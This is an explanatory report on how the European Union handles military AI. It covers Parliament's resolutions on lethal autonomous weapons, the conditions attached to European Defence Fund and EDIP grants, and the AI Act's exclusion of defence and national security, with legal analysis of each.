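# The European Union and military AI: the AI Act's defence exclusion, defence research funding and positions on autonomous weapons

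## Parliament's call for a ban in 2018 and its guidelines of 2021

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, from sorting satellite pictures and planning supply routes to aiming and firing weapons. The European Union commands no army and has little power over the forces of its 27 member states, but its institutions have dealt with military AI since 2018. The European Parliament has passed resolutions, the EU's defence fund pays for research under a condition about autonomous weapons, lawmakers excluded defence from the AI Act, and EU diplomats speak at United Nations talks in Geneva. Parliament's resolutions came first, and the earliest dealt with weapons that pick their own targets.

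### Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the EU's powers

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS, or "killer robot" in headlines) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. No treaty defines the term, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted the lack of an agreed definition in a report on an expert meeting in 2014. The ICRC looked instead at the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. Under this approach, a weapon that performs these functions by itself counts as autonomous, even if it is otherwise crude. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, later excluded remote-controlled systems and automatic systems whose programming makes their action totally predictable.

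With an ordinary armed drone, a crew at a distant base watches the camera picture, decides that the truck on the screen is a target and fires. By contrast, soldiers launch the Israeli Harpy from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, for hours if necessary, and when it detects a radar signal it flies into the source and destroys it. The soldiers chose the area and the kind of target, but no one chose that particular radar or looked at what stood next to it. With a camera and image-recognition software in place of the radar detector, the same aircraft could hunt vehicles or people, which is what campaigners fear most.

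Their legal argument rests on international humanitarian law, the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, keep the harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions beforehand. These duties require judgement about a particular situation, and a court can punish only a person for getting it wrong. Parliament and the campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", which means that a person must really decide which targets to select and attack. The phrase is widely supported but has no agreed definition. It is unclear, for example, whether an operator with three seconds to veto an attack has such control, or an engineer who tested the software a year earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, disagreed with the Dutch government of the day, which, according to the Campaign's *Heed the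 European Parliament's Call* (2018), thought good programming before deployment was enough.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have held these talks in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva for a few days or weeks each year. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. The Campaign reported that most of the 88 states at the August 2018 session saw a need to keep some form of human control over the use of force. They could not agree on how to secure it.

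EU member states make their own decisions about weapons. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each of them. Governments can agree on a joint foreign-policy line, called a "common position", but as a rule this requires unanimity in the Council, where their ministers meet. Parliament has no vote there. It can pass non-binding resolutions and question the High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief, who must give its views due consideration under the Treaty. Parliament shares in the decision only when the EU makes ordinary law or spends money, so its best chance of turning an opinion on autonomous weapons into a rule was the defence fund.

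### The resolution of September 2018

Parliament had called for a ban before September 2018. In February 2014, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, members voted 534 to 49 for a resolution on armed drones that included a call to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Parliament repeated the call in July 2018 in its recommendations for the UN General Assembly, which passed by 390 votes to 103 with 110 abstentions, according to the Campaign's *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. The September text dealt only with autonomous weapons and included a deadline.

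Greens/EFA (2018) took credit for starting the debate and for the ideas in the text, but the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) lists six political groups as sponsors: the left-wing GUE/NGL, the Socialists, the Greens, the Liberals, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Eurosceptic EFDD. The resolution passed on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

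Parliament defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking individual targets. The definition covered systems ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines able to decide whom, when and where to fight. The European Science-Media Hub (2019), Parliament's science-information service, noted that it excluded remotely operated and merely automated systems. Members also stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons at the time.

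The last two statements are hard to reconcile with the first. Missiles that select their own targets already existed in 2018, and so did defences that shoot down incoming rockets without a human decision, as the Socialist member Eugen Freund told the chamber. If these count as autonomous weapons, it is hard to see how European arsenals held none. If they do not, the ban would have covered much less than its wording suggests. A treaty would have had to settle which weapons counted, but a resolution could leave that open, and the vagueness may well have made it easier for six groups to sign.

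In its 2018 resolution, Parliament called on the High Representative, the member states and the Council to adopt a common position on autonomous weapons before the CCW's annual meeting that November. The position had to secure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes the resolution as adding "including during deployment", which rules out the Dutch view that careful programming beforehand is enough. Parliament also asked the same bodies to work towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting the weapons, and said it was ready to write a similar position into the rules of the future defence fund.

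The EPP gave up a lot to join the other five groups. A week earlier it had tabled its own motion, one of seven that the groups put forward. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) also called for a common position with provisions on human control, but not for a ban. It warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could cost Europe its technological edge, and advantages on a future battlefield, if other major powers declined to accept similar rules. It also defined autonomous weapons far more narrowly, as those specifically designed to modify their own in-built logic, disregard their original tasking and change their rules of engagement without human interaction. Harpy does none of these things, and hardly any military would want a weapon that did, so a ban based on this definition would have prohibited almost nothing.

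Gahler and colleagues also offered a test for meaningful control, which the adopted text lacked. Under their test, an operator has meaningful control if he or she can change the system's tasking or break off an engagement to comply with the laws of war. The joint resolution called for control over target selection itself, which is much more demanding than a power to interrupt.

The worry about a military edge also came up in the debate on 11 September, most sharply from Anna Fotyga of the conservative ECR group, which was not among the sponsors. She argued that the danger lay mainly with authoritarian regimes, which tend not to submit to international law anyway, and that they could use a ban to manipulate the democracies that kept it. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018) records two replies from supporters of the ban. Reinhard Bütikofer of the Greens thought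 such weapons, once they existed, would most probably not stay in the hands of states. Arne Lietz, a Socialist, pointed to the international outlawing of chemical weapons as a model. Neither reply fully answers Fotyga's point, since rivals that ignore a ban would have the weapons either way. Supporters could fairly say, however, that Parliament was asking for an international treaty and not for Europe to disarm alone.

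Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, answered for the EU. She said that humans should always make the decisions on the use of lethal force, and that states and people remain accountable for what their weapons do. She welcomed the first set of guiding principles, which the Geneva experts had just agreed, and promised to raise the subject with defence ministers. Lietz, in the same debate, called the Geneva session a failure. Mogherini was non-committal on the ban. She said that member states held different views on some issues, that there was no agreement yet on any regulatory measure, and that a quarrel over the forum could produce "an empty instrument" without the support of the states that mattered. She argued for settling the content first.

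Mogherini put content first, the reverse of Parliament's order. A reason for this was that a treaty would have little effect without the countries most opposed to a ban, which Conn reported were the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel at the August session. Neena Gill, another Socialist, exposed a weakness in this approach by asking how the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service defined meaningful human control, and what type and degree of control they had in mind. Mogherini did not yet have an answer to this central question. She replied that even the definition of the weapons was not fully clear and that sound technical work had to come first. She closed by promising to take Parliament's positions into full consideration, which the Treaty already broadly required.

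*Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (EEAS, 2018) summarises Mogherini's position in four points: international law applies to all weapons, humans decide on lethal force and remain accountable, the CCW is the right forum, and policy should not hamper civilian research. It adds that Parliament's resolution reflected this position. The resolution did so on human control, but Parliament's main demand, a binding prohibition, is not among the four points.

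### The guidelines of January 2021

The second text, of 20 January 2021, came out of an own-initiative report, which a committee writes without any bill before it. It covered AI in war, civilian life and the exercise of state power. The rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting, was Gilles Lebreton of the French Rassemblement National, who sat with the far-right Identity and Democracy group. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that the purpose was to make recommendations for AI in "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health".

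In 2021, Parliament asked for a common European legal framework for military AI in general, with shared definitions and ethical principles. According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, AI for defence should be accountable, fair, traceable, reliable and governable. Members also wanted the EU to take a lead, with the UN, in promoting a global framework for military AI. The 2021 guidelines were much broader than the 2018 call for a ban, which dealt only with weapons that attack on their own. Their principles would also cover programs that rank targets for a human commander or plan supply convoys.

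The 2021 guidelines made human control a requirement for all AI, civil and military. A person must always be able to correct, halt or disable a system if it behaves unexpectedly, or if outsiders attack it, interfere with it or get hold of it. This is close to the power to interrupt that Gahler and colleagues had proposed in 2018, and it is a sensible minimum for most software. It would be too weak for weapons, because disabling a weapon does little for someone it has already hit. Parliament asked for more in the case of weapons. *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, from the defence publisher Janes, quotes a passage under which a human "exercising meaningful control and judgement" must always decide to select a target and take lethal action.

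Parliament held that autonomous decision-making does not absolve people of responsibility, and that it must always be possible to identify the human responsible for a decision. For weapons, this means someone has to keep a record of who authorised what, and with which information. Without that record, investigators could not trace an unlawful strike back to a person.

The 2021 guidelines are hardest to follow on which autonomous weapons to allow and which to prohibit. Members recalled their demand for a common position against systems capable of attack without meaningful human control and for negotiations on a prohibition. They insisted on an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots", and Janes reported that they also called for a ban on humanlike weapons. But in the same part of the text they accepted that LAWS could be lawful under strict human control, provided they met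 a minimum set of requirements and were used only as a last resort. This contradicts the 2018 definition, by which a weapon under strict human control is not a LAWS.

The passage makes sense only if "LAWS" has two meanings. In the demand for a ban it means weapons that attack without human control, and in the "last resort" clause it must mean weapons with autonomous functions that a person still controls. On this reading, Parliament would prohibit the first kind outright and tolerate the second under conditions. One such condition, in a draft committee opinion preserved by Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, is that any AI-enabled system in military use should at least be able to distinguish between combatants and non-combatants. The argument of 2018 continued in the amendments to that opinion. One member wanted to add that no AI system should ever be permitted to decide automatically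 to end a human life, while another wanted a warning that authoritarian states would seek military superiority in AI at Europe's expense.

Outside war, the guidelines dealt with what officials may hand over to machines:

- Member states should assess the risks before they automate anything connected with state authority, such as the administration of justice. AI may not replace a human in passing judgment, and courts that rely on evidence from AI must give reasons for their decisions.
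- The Commission should examine what a moratorium on facial recognition would mean, until the technical standards fully respect fundamental rights.
- Public authorities should face an explicit ban on mass social scoring, the rating of citizens through monitoring of their behaviour.
- In public health, AI must respect the protection of patients' personal data.

Parliament's position on social scoring later became binding law through the AI Act of 2024. The Act excludes defence, so it did not give legal force to the passages on military AI.

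The guidelines passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The votes in favour made up 53 per cent of those taking part, compared with 82 per cent for the resolution of September 2018. Neither the official summary nor Parltrack's record gives a reason for the drop, but the breadth of the text probably contributed. Members voted separately on seven paragraphs, and someone who wanted autonomous weapons banned could still object to the passages on facial recognition or to a European legal framework that extended to defence. The 274 votes against should therefore not be read as votes for autonomous weapons. The recommendations of July 2018, which were also broad and included a call for a ban, had passed by a much smaller margin than the September resolution. Some members may also have disliked voting for a report by a far-right rapporteur.

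The 2018 resolution opposes autonomous weapons more strongly than the 2021 guidelines do. It deals only with those weapons, names a date and does not mention a last resort. The 2021 text is more useful for drafting rules because it covers all military AI and gives some detail on what human control involves.

### The common position that Parliament asked for

Little had been achieved by the November 2018 deadline. The European Science-Media Hub reported that the CCW meeting allowed the expert group to continue, but cut its time from ten days in 2018 to seven in 2019. In January 2021 MEPs were still calling for the "urgent adoption" of a common position.

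The governments' views in 2018 explain much of the delay. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that the then 28 member states disagreed widely. Austria, together with Brazil and Chile, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, which Germany saw as a step towards new law and France as the final outcome. Ireland called negotiations premature, and Italy thought existing rules could deal with the concerns. Ana Gomes, for the Socialists, told Mogherini that the reluctant governments included Britain and France, which had their own combat-drone projects, Taranis and nEUROn. Under the unanimity rule, any one of these governments could have blocked a position in favour of a ban.

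EU governments did share a weaker position, which supported human control and respect for the laws of war but did not commit them to a binding ban. Mogherini could already describe an EU position at the UN in 2018, and EU diplomats have continued to deliver joint statements in Geneva. EU texts also had not settled what the weapons are. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) reports a search of the EU's legal database for documents that mention autonomous weapons and date from after July 2023, when the UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement. The search found no definition of LAWS.

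## The European Defence Fund: AI projects and the condition on autonomous weapons

The Treaty on European Union bars the EU from funding military operations from its common budget, and for decades weapons research was left to national governments. The EU began funding joint projects through two trial schemes, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme. The European Defence Fund (EDF) replaced them in 2021 and runs until the end of 2027.

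*Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bases the Fund on Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU support industrial competitiveness, and on Articles 182(4), 183 and 188, which deal with research programmes. The Fund therefore went through the ordinary legislative procedure, and Parliament used its vote to add a rule on autonomous weapons.

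### How the Fund works

In 2024 the European Parliament and Council set the Fund's budget at €9.453 billion for the seven years, a third of it for research and the rest for development. (The Commission's web page, *The European Defence Fund in detail*, gives a total of nearly €7.3 billion, although its two parts add up to €8 billion.) Each year the Commission and representatives of the member states draw up a work programme of topics, such as a new rocket launcher, and consortia compete for grants to work on them. A consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. Norway takes part alongside the member states, and Ukraine could apply for the first time in 2026.

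The Fund can pay the full cost of research. Under the rules in force at the end of 2025, it paid at most 20 per cent of the cost of a prototype, plus bonuses of up to 35 percentage points, for example for involving small firms. Companies or governments had to pay the rest, and at least two governments had to document that they meant to buy the product or use the technology. The EU does not own the results of development projects, and member states still decide on exports.

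Every proposal also goes through an ethics check. The consortium first fills in a self-assessment. The Commission screens it with the help of independent experts, and proposals that raise serious ethical issues get a closer assessment. The Commission can attach conditions to the grant, and under Article 7(4) it must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

### The condition, clause by clause

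Under Article 10(6), the Fund cannot support products that international law prohibits. It also cannot pay for developing lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over two decisions, "selection and engagement", in strikes "against humans". It may still pay for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

None of these terms is among the 24 that Article 2 of the regulation defines. "Lethal" is the easiest to interpret. It does not cover sensors or supply robots, and probably does not cover an autonomous device meant to stun people rather than kill them.

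The word "possibility" matters far more, because it means the condition concerns a weapon's design and has little to do with how anyone will use it. An attack drone might have one setting in which an operator confirms each target and another in which it attacks on its own. A consortium could argue that this drone qualifies because the first setting offers the possibility of control, even if the army that buys it only ever uses the second. There is a reasonable case for this wording, because an engineer can build in an approval step but cannot make a soldier use it.

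The standard of "meaningful human control" comes from Parliament's 2018 resolution and is as uncertain in the law as it was there. The word "meaningful" should at least exclude an abort button that nobody could press in time. "Selection and engagement" covers two decisions, which target to attack and whether to go ahead. On the natural reading, a person must be able to control both. If a soldier marks a man on a screen and the software then decides whether to shoot him, the soldier controls only the first decision.

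The last phrase, "against humans", narrows the condition most. It leaves out weapons that attack objects, although existing weapons that select their own targets mostly attack objects. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, would probably qualify for a grant if a European consortium proposed it today.

The condition also covers only what the Fund pays for. Member states can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money. Article 10 would not stop a company from finishing an EU-funded drone and then removing the human approval step with a government's money.

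### Three imagined projects

Suppose a consortium proposes a swarm of small drones that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without human approval, killing their crews. Whether this is a strike "against humans" depends on whether the phrase refers to what the weapon is designed to detect or to the people it hits. The first reading is more likely. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the disarmament organisation Article 36, connects the phrase with the international debate on "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, which use sensors to detect people. The swarm is eligible on that reading, and could still become eligible on the second if the designers added a setting in which an operator approves each attack.

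The exclusion does not apply to a missile-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without a human decision, because its targets are missiles, not people. Such a system would not need the exception for defensive systems, which matters only for defences that might strike people, such as an automatic gun guarding a base or an air-defence battery that fires at manned aircraft. The exception's scope is uncertain, because an army could also describe an attack on the crew of a rocket launcher as a countermeasure.

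Software that sifts phone records and drone video and recommends whom to strike would most likely pass Article 10(6), because it is not itself a weapon and an officer makes the final decision. This would hold even if the officer approved each name after a few seconds. The ethics check is better suited to this case. According to Turek, the Commission's guidelines require applicants whose AI supports human decisions to explain how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. Applicants must also state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. These questions cover more than the condition does, but the outcome depends on the judgement of the Commission and its experts.

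### How Parliament got the condition, and who applies it

The Commission's original proposal had no such exclusion. Turek traces the wording back to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. It covered products "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" and made their eligibility depend on developments in international law. The recital alone would not have excluded any products, because no treaty prohibited such weapons.

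Parliament wanted a binding exclusion and took its first version almost word for word from the 2018 resolution. That version covered weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking "individual targets", whether people or objects. The final text narrowed the exclusion by adding the word "possibility", restricting it to human targets and making an exception for defence. Parliament did get the rule moved from the recitals into the articles, which gave it legal force. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* shows that the recital kept a reference to future treaties. If states ever agree to prohibit some autonomous weapons, the first sentence of Article 10(6) would exclude those weapons from the Fund without any change to the regulation.

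Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. She notes that all 27 governments voted for it in the Council, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. In her view, those governments have accepted the term as workable law. The argument has some force, but the governments were voting on a fund worth billions, and the condition was only one paragraph of the text. A government could accept the term as a test for EU grants and still reject it as a limit on its own army.

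Turek also argues that lawmakers would not have needed the second sentence if they had thought existing international law was enough. The argument is persuasive about Parliament, which had been asking for a new treaty for years, but some governments may have seen the sentence as just a harmless precaution.

The Commission applies the condition when it selects projects, but little is public about how it does so. In 2024 Turek was still recommending that states invite EDF officials to the international talks to explain how they test for meaningful human control. The Commission's overview of the Fund mentions no project refused on this ground. Even if none has been refused, that would prove little, because applicants know the rule beforehand and can design a human approval step into the weapon.

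### AI in the 2026 programme

By December 2025 the Fund had supported 224 projects with around €4 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). The 2026 programme adds about €1 billion for 31 topics. Half of the money goes to major military equipment, a quarter to future technologies, and a quarter to innovation and smaller firms. The Commission's examples of future technologies include using AI and swarms of small robots and drones to track what is happening on a battlefield.

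That quarter does not measure the EU's spending on military AI, because it also covers quantum-secured networks, energy systems and the removal of chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. It leaves out the most expensive topic with autonomy in its title, a semi-autonomous ship, which the Commission counts as major equipment.

A better estimate starts from the individual topics. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* gives budgets by category, and some categories contain several topics. Five of the 31 topics have AI or autonomy in their titles:

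| Topic | Budget |
|---|---|
| Medium-size semi-autonomous surface vessel | €90 million |
| AI framework for military decision-making and training | €16 million |
| AI-based situational awareness with swarms of small robots and drones (two topics) | part of €70 million, shared with military cloud services |
| Autonomous and automatic air-to-air refuelling | part of €69 million, shared with two other air-combat topics |

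The first two add up to €106 million, about a tenth of the programme. If the swarm and refuelling topics received all the funding in their categories, the total would be €245 million, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. Neither the announcement nor the list of calls gives an official total for AI.

Topic titles can overstate or understate the role of autonomy. Much of the €90 million for the ship will presumably go on its hull, engines and radar. On the other hand, the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) include a need for autonomy in topics whose titles don't suggest it, such as the €15 million topic on decontamination. Soldiers now clean vehicles and equipment largely by hand at central sites, where an enemy can easily spot them. The Commission wants robotic and autonomous systems to take over some of the work. It also wants software that weighs cleaning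 time against operational needs, with one mode for specialists and another for non-specialists in an emergency.

The swarm project is a competition, with one topic funding the teams and the other funding the organiser. The AI framework is meant to help train officers and support their decisions, so it is the closest of the five to the imagined targeting software, although its title does not mention targeting.

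The condition on autonomous weapons barely affects most of these topics, because tanker aircraft, decontamination robots and swarms that only observe are not weapons. The ship is the most likely exception, depending on what weapons it carries and who decides to fire them.

The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026) reported 612 proposals, 49 per cent more than the year before.

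### The 2025 evaluation and the changes that followed

The Commission adopted its interim evaluation of the Fund on 17 June 2025. The main findings appear in the recitals of a proposed law to simplify defence rules, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The evaluation found the Fund effective and relevant overall, but judged the criteria for choosing projects overly complex, unclear and hard to apply. The recitals do not connect these findings with autonomous weapons.

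Parliament and the Council agreed on the new law in May 2026, and EU ambassadors confirmed the agreement in June. The law allows work programmes that cover several years, simplifies the award criteria and lets the Fund pay for tests in Ukraine, with effect from January 2025. The recitals list the chance to test equipment under realistic operational conditions as a benefit. Testing in Ukraine could make the condition on autonomous weapons more important in practice, because developers working near a front line will be under pressure to build weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

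### Newer programmes

The Fund pays for research and development, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the EU has also begun to support production and joint purchasing. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2643 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) created the main programme for this, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), in December 2025. EDIP has €1.2 billion until the end of 2027, plus €300 million for Ukraine's defence industry.

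EDIP's own rule on autonomous weapons is worded differently. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, excludes lethal autonomous systems that operate "outside a responsible chain of human command and control" and those that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. The rule does not use the term "meaningful human control".

EDIP's rule is broader than the Fund's in that it is not restricted to strikes against humans, has no exception for defensive systems, and applies to production and purchasing. But its standard of control is probably lower. For example, the Fund cannot pay to develop a drone that recognises and attacks enemy soldiers if an operator has no way to approve its targets. Under EDIP, a consortium could argue that the officer who orders the launch belongs to a responsible chain of command, and that the drone is lawful in places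 where there are no civilians. That argument might fail, but it would hardly be possible under the Fund's rule.

EDIP can also support large joint projects. In September 2026 the Council made five of them eligible for EDIP funding (Singsit, 2026, *EU Council approves five joint defence projects for EDIP funding*). The exclusion applies to them too.

SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in loans for joint arms purchases, is far larger. Governments adopted it through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106 of 27 May 2025* (2025) under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency provision that gives Parliament no vote. Parliament therefore could not insist on a condition as it had with the Fund. Recital 15 lists AI, drones and anti-drone systems among the things governments may buy with the loans, without any condition about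 human control. However, binding exclusions do not usually appear in recitals, so one may still apply.

In October 2026 Parliament also approved AGILE, a €115 million programme of quick grants for small defence firms. The vote was 536 to 101, and the programme still needed the Council's final approval, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026).

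The Fund's condition on autonomous weapons may not last beyond 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would merge 14 programmes, including the Fund and EDIP, into a European Competitiveness Fund under the next long-term budget. It would also repeal Regulation 2021/697, including the condition in Article 10(6), so the new fund would need its own rule to prevent EU funding of the same weapons.

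## The AI Act leaves out defence: the text of 2024 and its limits

In January 2021 Parliament asked for a common legal framework for military AI. Three months later the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but excluded military AI. The Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps border guards detect people, must manage the risks, check their training data, document how the systems work and show that they meet the requirements before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes must be labelled, and providers of most other AI systems have few duties or none.

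The exclusion in Article 2(3) is much wider than the one the Commission proposed, mainly because governments wanted to exempt their intelligence services as well as their armies.

### How national security got into the text

The Commission's draft excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". According to France, Commission officials thought that national security fell outside the law by nature and did not need to be mentioned. The written comments from autumn 2021 in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) show that nine governments still asked for an explicit exclusion: the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Spain, Sweden and France. Most cited the treaty rule that national security is the member states' responsibility.

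Sweden and France also worried about the EU's Court of Justice. Sweden concluded from the court's October 2020 judgments that the treaty rule alone might not keep security measures out of an EU law. It therefore wanted a clause modelled on one that governments had drafted for the ePrivacy Regulation. That clause covered companies as well as state bodies.

Czechia objected on more practical grounds. Under the Commission's draft, an intelligence agency that wrote its own software would fall outside the law, but one that bought the same software from a company would not, because the product would be on the market. Czechia also thought the word "exclusively" was too strict, since a space-defence system might one day have to deal with an asteroid. Estonia asked for a recital explaining that the Act did not cover lethal autonomous weapons, because international law governs them. Malta, unlike the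 rest, wanted the law to cover military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human-rights impact assessment.

On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired meetings of the Council of the European Union, added an exclusion for national security to the draft, as a Council compromise text shows. A year later the governments' joint position excluded defence too. France told a meeting of EU ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion had to stay "at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, 2025). Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later supported France's position.

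Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's wording, which had no exclusion for national security. The governments won that exclusion in the final negotiations. An unnamed Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over it had been one of the toughest.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the final text of the exclusion, which has three parts. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, even where a state entrusts security tasks to a company. This mostly restates the treaties. A government could cite it in court, but a developer could not use it to tell whether a particular product is exempt.

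The middle part, which is the most important, takes AI systems out of the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells them, supplies them for first use or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because the exclusion attaches to each of these acts separately, the Act can apply to a program when a company uses it but not when an army does. The words "with or without modification" mean that an army can retrain a civilian product without taking on a manufacturer's duties. "Regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to contractors, which deals with the Czech complaint, and the final text kept the word "exclusively".

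The last part of the exclusion concerns output. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces, even if the software never enters the EU. If an American company analyses satellite pictures on its own servers and sends a European army a list of suspected missile sites, the company is exempt as long as the list is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The company loses the exemption if the army passes the list to customs officers looking for smugglers.

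The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security". In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether a force that uses face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a military purpose. Adding "defence" to the article broadened the exclusion but did not answer that question.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, adopt the Court's definition of national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. Under the guidelines, the exemption depends on the purpose for which a system is used, whoever the user is. A private firm that identifies faces for an intelligence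 agency can be exempt, while police investigating crimes are not. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, must follow the Act.

The middle and last parts of the defence exclusion mention only AI "systems", although other paragraphs of Article 2 mention "systems or AI models". If a company sold a general-purpose model (such as the language model underneath a chatbot) only to defence ministries, it would therefore probably have to rely on the opening part for an exemption.

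### The reasons in Recital 24

Lawmakers explained the exclusion in Recital 24, which is not binding but guides courts in interpreting the article. For military and defence purposes, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites the member states' responsibility for national security and the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law. International law is therefore "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, the recital cites the states' sole responsibility for that area, its operational needs and the national rules that already apply to it.

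The reasons for excluding national security do not include international law. The laws of war restrict how an army may use a targeting program, but they do not apply to an intelligence service that scans faces at a railway station in peacetime, so the people it scans depend on national law and human-rights law for protection.

The rest of the recital deals with systems that have several purposes or change from one to another.

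### One program in four situations

If a company makes software that finds people and vehicles in drone video and sells it only to an army, neither has any duties under the AI Act for that software. The army must still obey the laws of war, and its contract with the company may require tests, but no AI Act authority checks the product.

Suppose the maker sells the same software to the army and to firms that inspect pipelines. The software is then no longer sold exclusively for military purposes, so the maker must comply with the Act for the whole product. The maker's duties depend on the civilian uses. It has few duties for software that spots a digger near a pipeline, but if it also offers the software to police for identifying people, it must meet the high-risk requirements. The pipeline firms have any duties that apply to their own use. The army has no duties under the Act because its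 use remains exempt.

The Act is hardest to apply to software that was built for an army and later lent to the border police. Under Recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement or another civilian purpose brings a system within the Act, and the body using it that way must ensure that it complies. The European Commission adds that this body must verify compliance before that use begins. Detecting people for border control is a high-risk use, and a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The border police would then have to document training data that they did not collect and that the army may regard as secret. The maker probably has no duties, because it sold only to the army. It is less clear whether the army becomes a provider by handing the system over.

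Finally, an army might buy software that a company developed for farmers to count sheep. The company keeps the duties that came with the civilian sale, but the Act imposes almost none on software of this kind. The army has no duties under the Act, even if it retrains the software to look for tanks, and the company is not responsible under the Act for what the army does with it.

### The Court's rulings

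The judgments that worried Sweden concerned national laws that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data or hand it to the security services. The Court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies, and only activity that is purely the state's own falls outside it.

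The AI Act exempts companies too. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that this arguably contradicts the case law, which ranks above the Act. The civil-liberties group Statewatch also sees a conflict in its report *Automating Authority* (2025) and expects years of litigation.

Governments can reasonably reply that the AI Act differs from the law in the telecoms cases. That older law's exclusion for state security did not mention private companies, and the Court read it as covering only the state. The AI Act's exclusion effectively includes companies because it applies "regardless of the type of entity", and lawmakers can normally decide what a law covers. Sweden's 2021 comments show that this wording was a deliberate response to the Court. The judges could still interpret "exclusively" and "national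 security" narrowly, which seems more likely than striking down the exclusion.

Other EU laws limit the exclusion's practical effect. Vogiatzoglou notes that data protection law still applies when an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider or the police collected. This would matter little when armies analyse images of foreign battlefields, but it matters for domestic surveillance.

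### National security, public security and the choice of label

The Act covers public security, which includes ordinary policing, but excludes national security. The legal definitions overlap, since both refer to threats to the fundamental interests of society. The Court separates them by how serious and specific the threat is. National security concerns a concrete danger to the state, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and unrest. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test when putting a product on the market. A developer does not know whether the customer will use a face-recognition system against a terrorist cell or a gang of car thieves.

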